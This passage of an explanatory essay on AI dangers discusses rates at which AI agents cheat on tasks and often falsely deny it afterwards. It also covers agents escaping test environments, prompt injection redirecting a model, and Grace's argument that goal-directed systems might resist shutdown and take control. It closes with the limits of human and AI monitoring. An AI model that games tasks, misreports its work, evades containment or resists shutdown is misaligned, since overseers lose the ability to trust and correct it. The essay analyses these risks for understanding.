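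As far as their developers have disclosed, all these models use much the same operations, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Operations that the models share can't explain why their rates differ. The most likely causes are what each developer rewarded, how hard it looked for cheating, and how often the model could do the task without cheating, but the test doesn't measure their separate effects.

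The 62.8% figure counts against the claim that a calculating machine can only do as it is told, and the 0.8% figure counts against the claim that such machines will inevitably cheat a lot.

The low figures need some caution. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance. A model might also cheat less when its situation looks like a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still recognise the general style. Earlier in the year, AISI had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

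A model can make a false denial without deliberately lying. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, apparently because that is how people explain addition. It had actually used a different method. An agent that has cheated might likewise produce the report that normally follows a finished job. Whether or not the report is a deliberate lie, a supervisor who relies on it will be wrong about what happened.

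Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that runs an agent 10,000 times a day would see about 80 cases of cheating daily. Most would probably do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports and rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. The most common category was overeagerness, at 43%, and only 6% of the reports involved reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that behaved well, so the collection gives examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

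Small cheats would matter more if they were signs of something worse, as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues. There is some evidence that they are. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Companies have also disclosed that agents left the test environments meant to contain them.

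### Loss of human control

The most disputed danger is that AI systems might permanently take control of the future away from people. In films, this usually happens because a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate its makers and fights to stay alive. The deflationary view is a good reply to arguments of this kind, because weighted sums and thresholds give us no reason to expect hatred or a will to live. The description doesn't prove that a network can't be conscious, but anyone who bases an argument for danger on consciousness has to provide separate evidence that networks are conscious.

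The arguments that researchers take more seriously don't depend on it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual one in order to look for holes in it:

1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, these will probably be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Systems with such aims would be able to take control of the future.

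The second step relies on the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. A system could resist being switched off for a similar reason. If it chooses plans by how well they keep a greenhouse at 20°C all summer, a plan in which someone switches it off in June will score badly, whether or not staying on is itself one of its goals.

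People would lose control in this way only if AI systems were competent over long periods and had stable aims that conflicted with ours, and if our attempts to correct them failed. The mechanism is relevant to each of these conditions in a different way.

**Long-range competence.** The arithmetic limits what a network can do in one pass, but running it in a loop with notes and feedback gets around much of that limit. In the Zero Energy runs, a model pursued one goal for 15 hours without human help. That is still far from outmanoeuvring governments and companies that notice and respond. How far models will get has to be judged from trends and measurements of their abilities, which have been growing quickly.

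**Stable aims.** Grace's main objection concerns the word "goal-directed". A *utility maximiser* always takes the action with the best expected result according to a single measure, so it has a reason to seize anything that might help. But no real system can do all the necessary calculation, and many useful systems needn't come close. Her spectrum of goal-directedness runs from a thermostat to a system that keeps your room at 68°F by upgrading the house, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. A machine between the two, built from a huge number of if-then rules, could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

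Grace uses an example to dispute the argument that a system with inconsistent preferences will tend to repair them and so become more like a maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before.

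She also doubts that buyers want maximisers, since employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules. Her essay predates ChatGPT, and it describes the possibility that most demand would be for systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about. That now looks implausible, because companies sell agents for their ability to bring things about. But her distinction still holds, because an agent can finish a programming job without wanting anything beyond it.

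The mechanism gives mixed evidence about stable aims. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so any tendency in them is present in every copy and every run. But what a model does also depends heavily on the text in front of it. Testers who hid instructions in what Nemotron 3.5 Super VL read could redirect it within 15 attacks 94% of the time, which suggests that it hardly has a firm aim of its own. Such a model is poorly suited to taking over the world but easy to misuse. Developers are training models to resist this kind of redirection, which is good if the models' aims are right but makes any mistakes in those aims more serious.

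Whether the aims would be bad enough is a question of degree. Grace points out that networks trained on photographs learn to draw convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose, so they might learn human values about as well. The comparison is weak because we can see whether a face has a nose, but a model that had learned to behave well only when someone was checking would look the same as one with good aims until nobody was checking. Grace acknowledges this possibility and says it would make a system's aims arbitrarily different from those it was trained on.

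Here the deflationary view makes the worry stronger. If networks learn surface patterns, a network that behaved well in training may have learned superficial signs of good behaviour, and we should expect it to become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. People who fear loss of control worry most about situations with no examples in training.

**Failure of correction.** Knowing the mechanism is more reassuring here. An agent acts only when a program runs the network, so whoever controls the computer can record every token and stop the program between any two tokens, which nobody can do to a human employee. But someone has to notice the problem in time. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,650 hours to read that much, or nearly two years of full-time work. In practice,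 other AI models have to do most of the monitoring, so people depend on the reliability of those models. Stopping an agent would also be much harder if it had copied itself to a computer that its owners didn't control, or if a company depended on it too much to switch it off.

People who agree about how networks work can therefore still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance to sufficient competence, a 90% chance to harmful stable aims given that competence, and a 90% chance to failed correction given both. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 77%. Someone else who puts the same three probabilities at 80%, 10% and 5% gets 0.4%. These numbers are invented, but the views of Yudkowsky and Soares differ from those of Narayanan and Kapoor at least as much. Grace takes neither side, and says the holes she lists might be fillable.

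The description of the mechanism therefore contributes something different to the assessment of each danger:

| Danger | What it requires | What the description settles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people trust | Plausible wrong answers, and people who act on them without checking | We should expect such errors, but it gives neither their rate nor how many people will rely on them |
| Misuse | Skill in the tool and bad intentions in the user | The machine needs no intentions of its own; its skill remains to be measured |
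| Prompt injection | An agent that reads text from strangers and has the power to act | Why the weakness exists, but not how far developers can reduce it |
| Behaviour against instructions | Training that rewards the wrong thing | No malice is necessary; the rate depends on the model |
| Loss of human control | Long-range competence, stable aims that conflict with ours, and failed correction | Arithmetic gives no reason to expect hatred or a will to live; all three requirements remain open |
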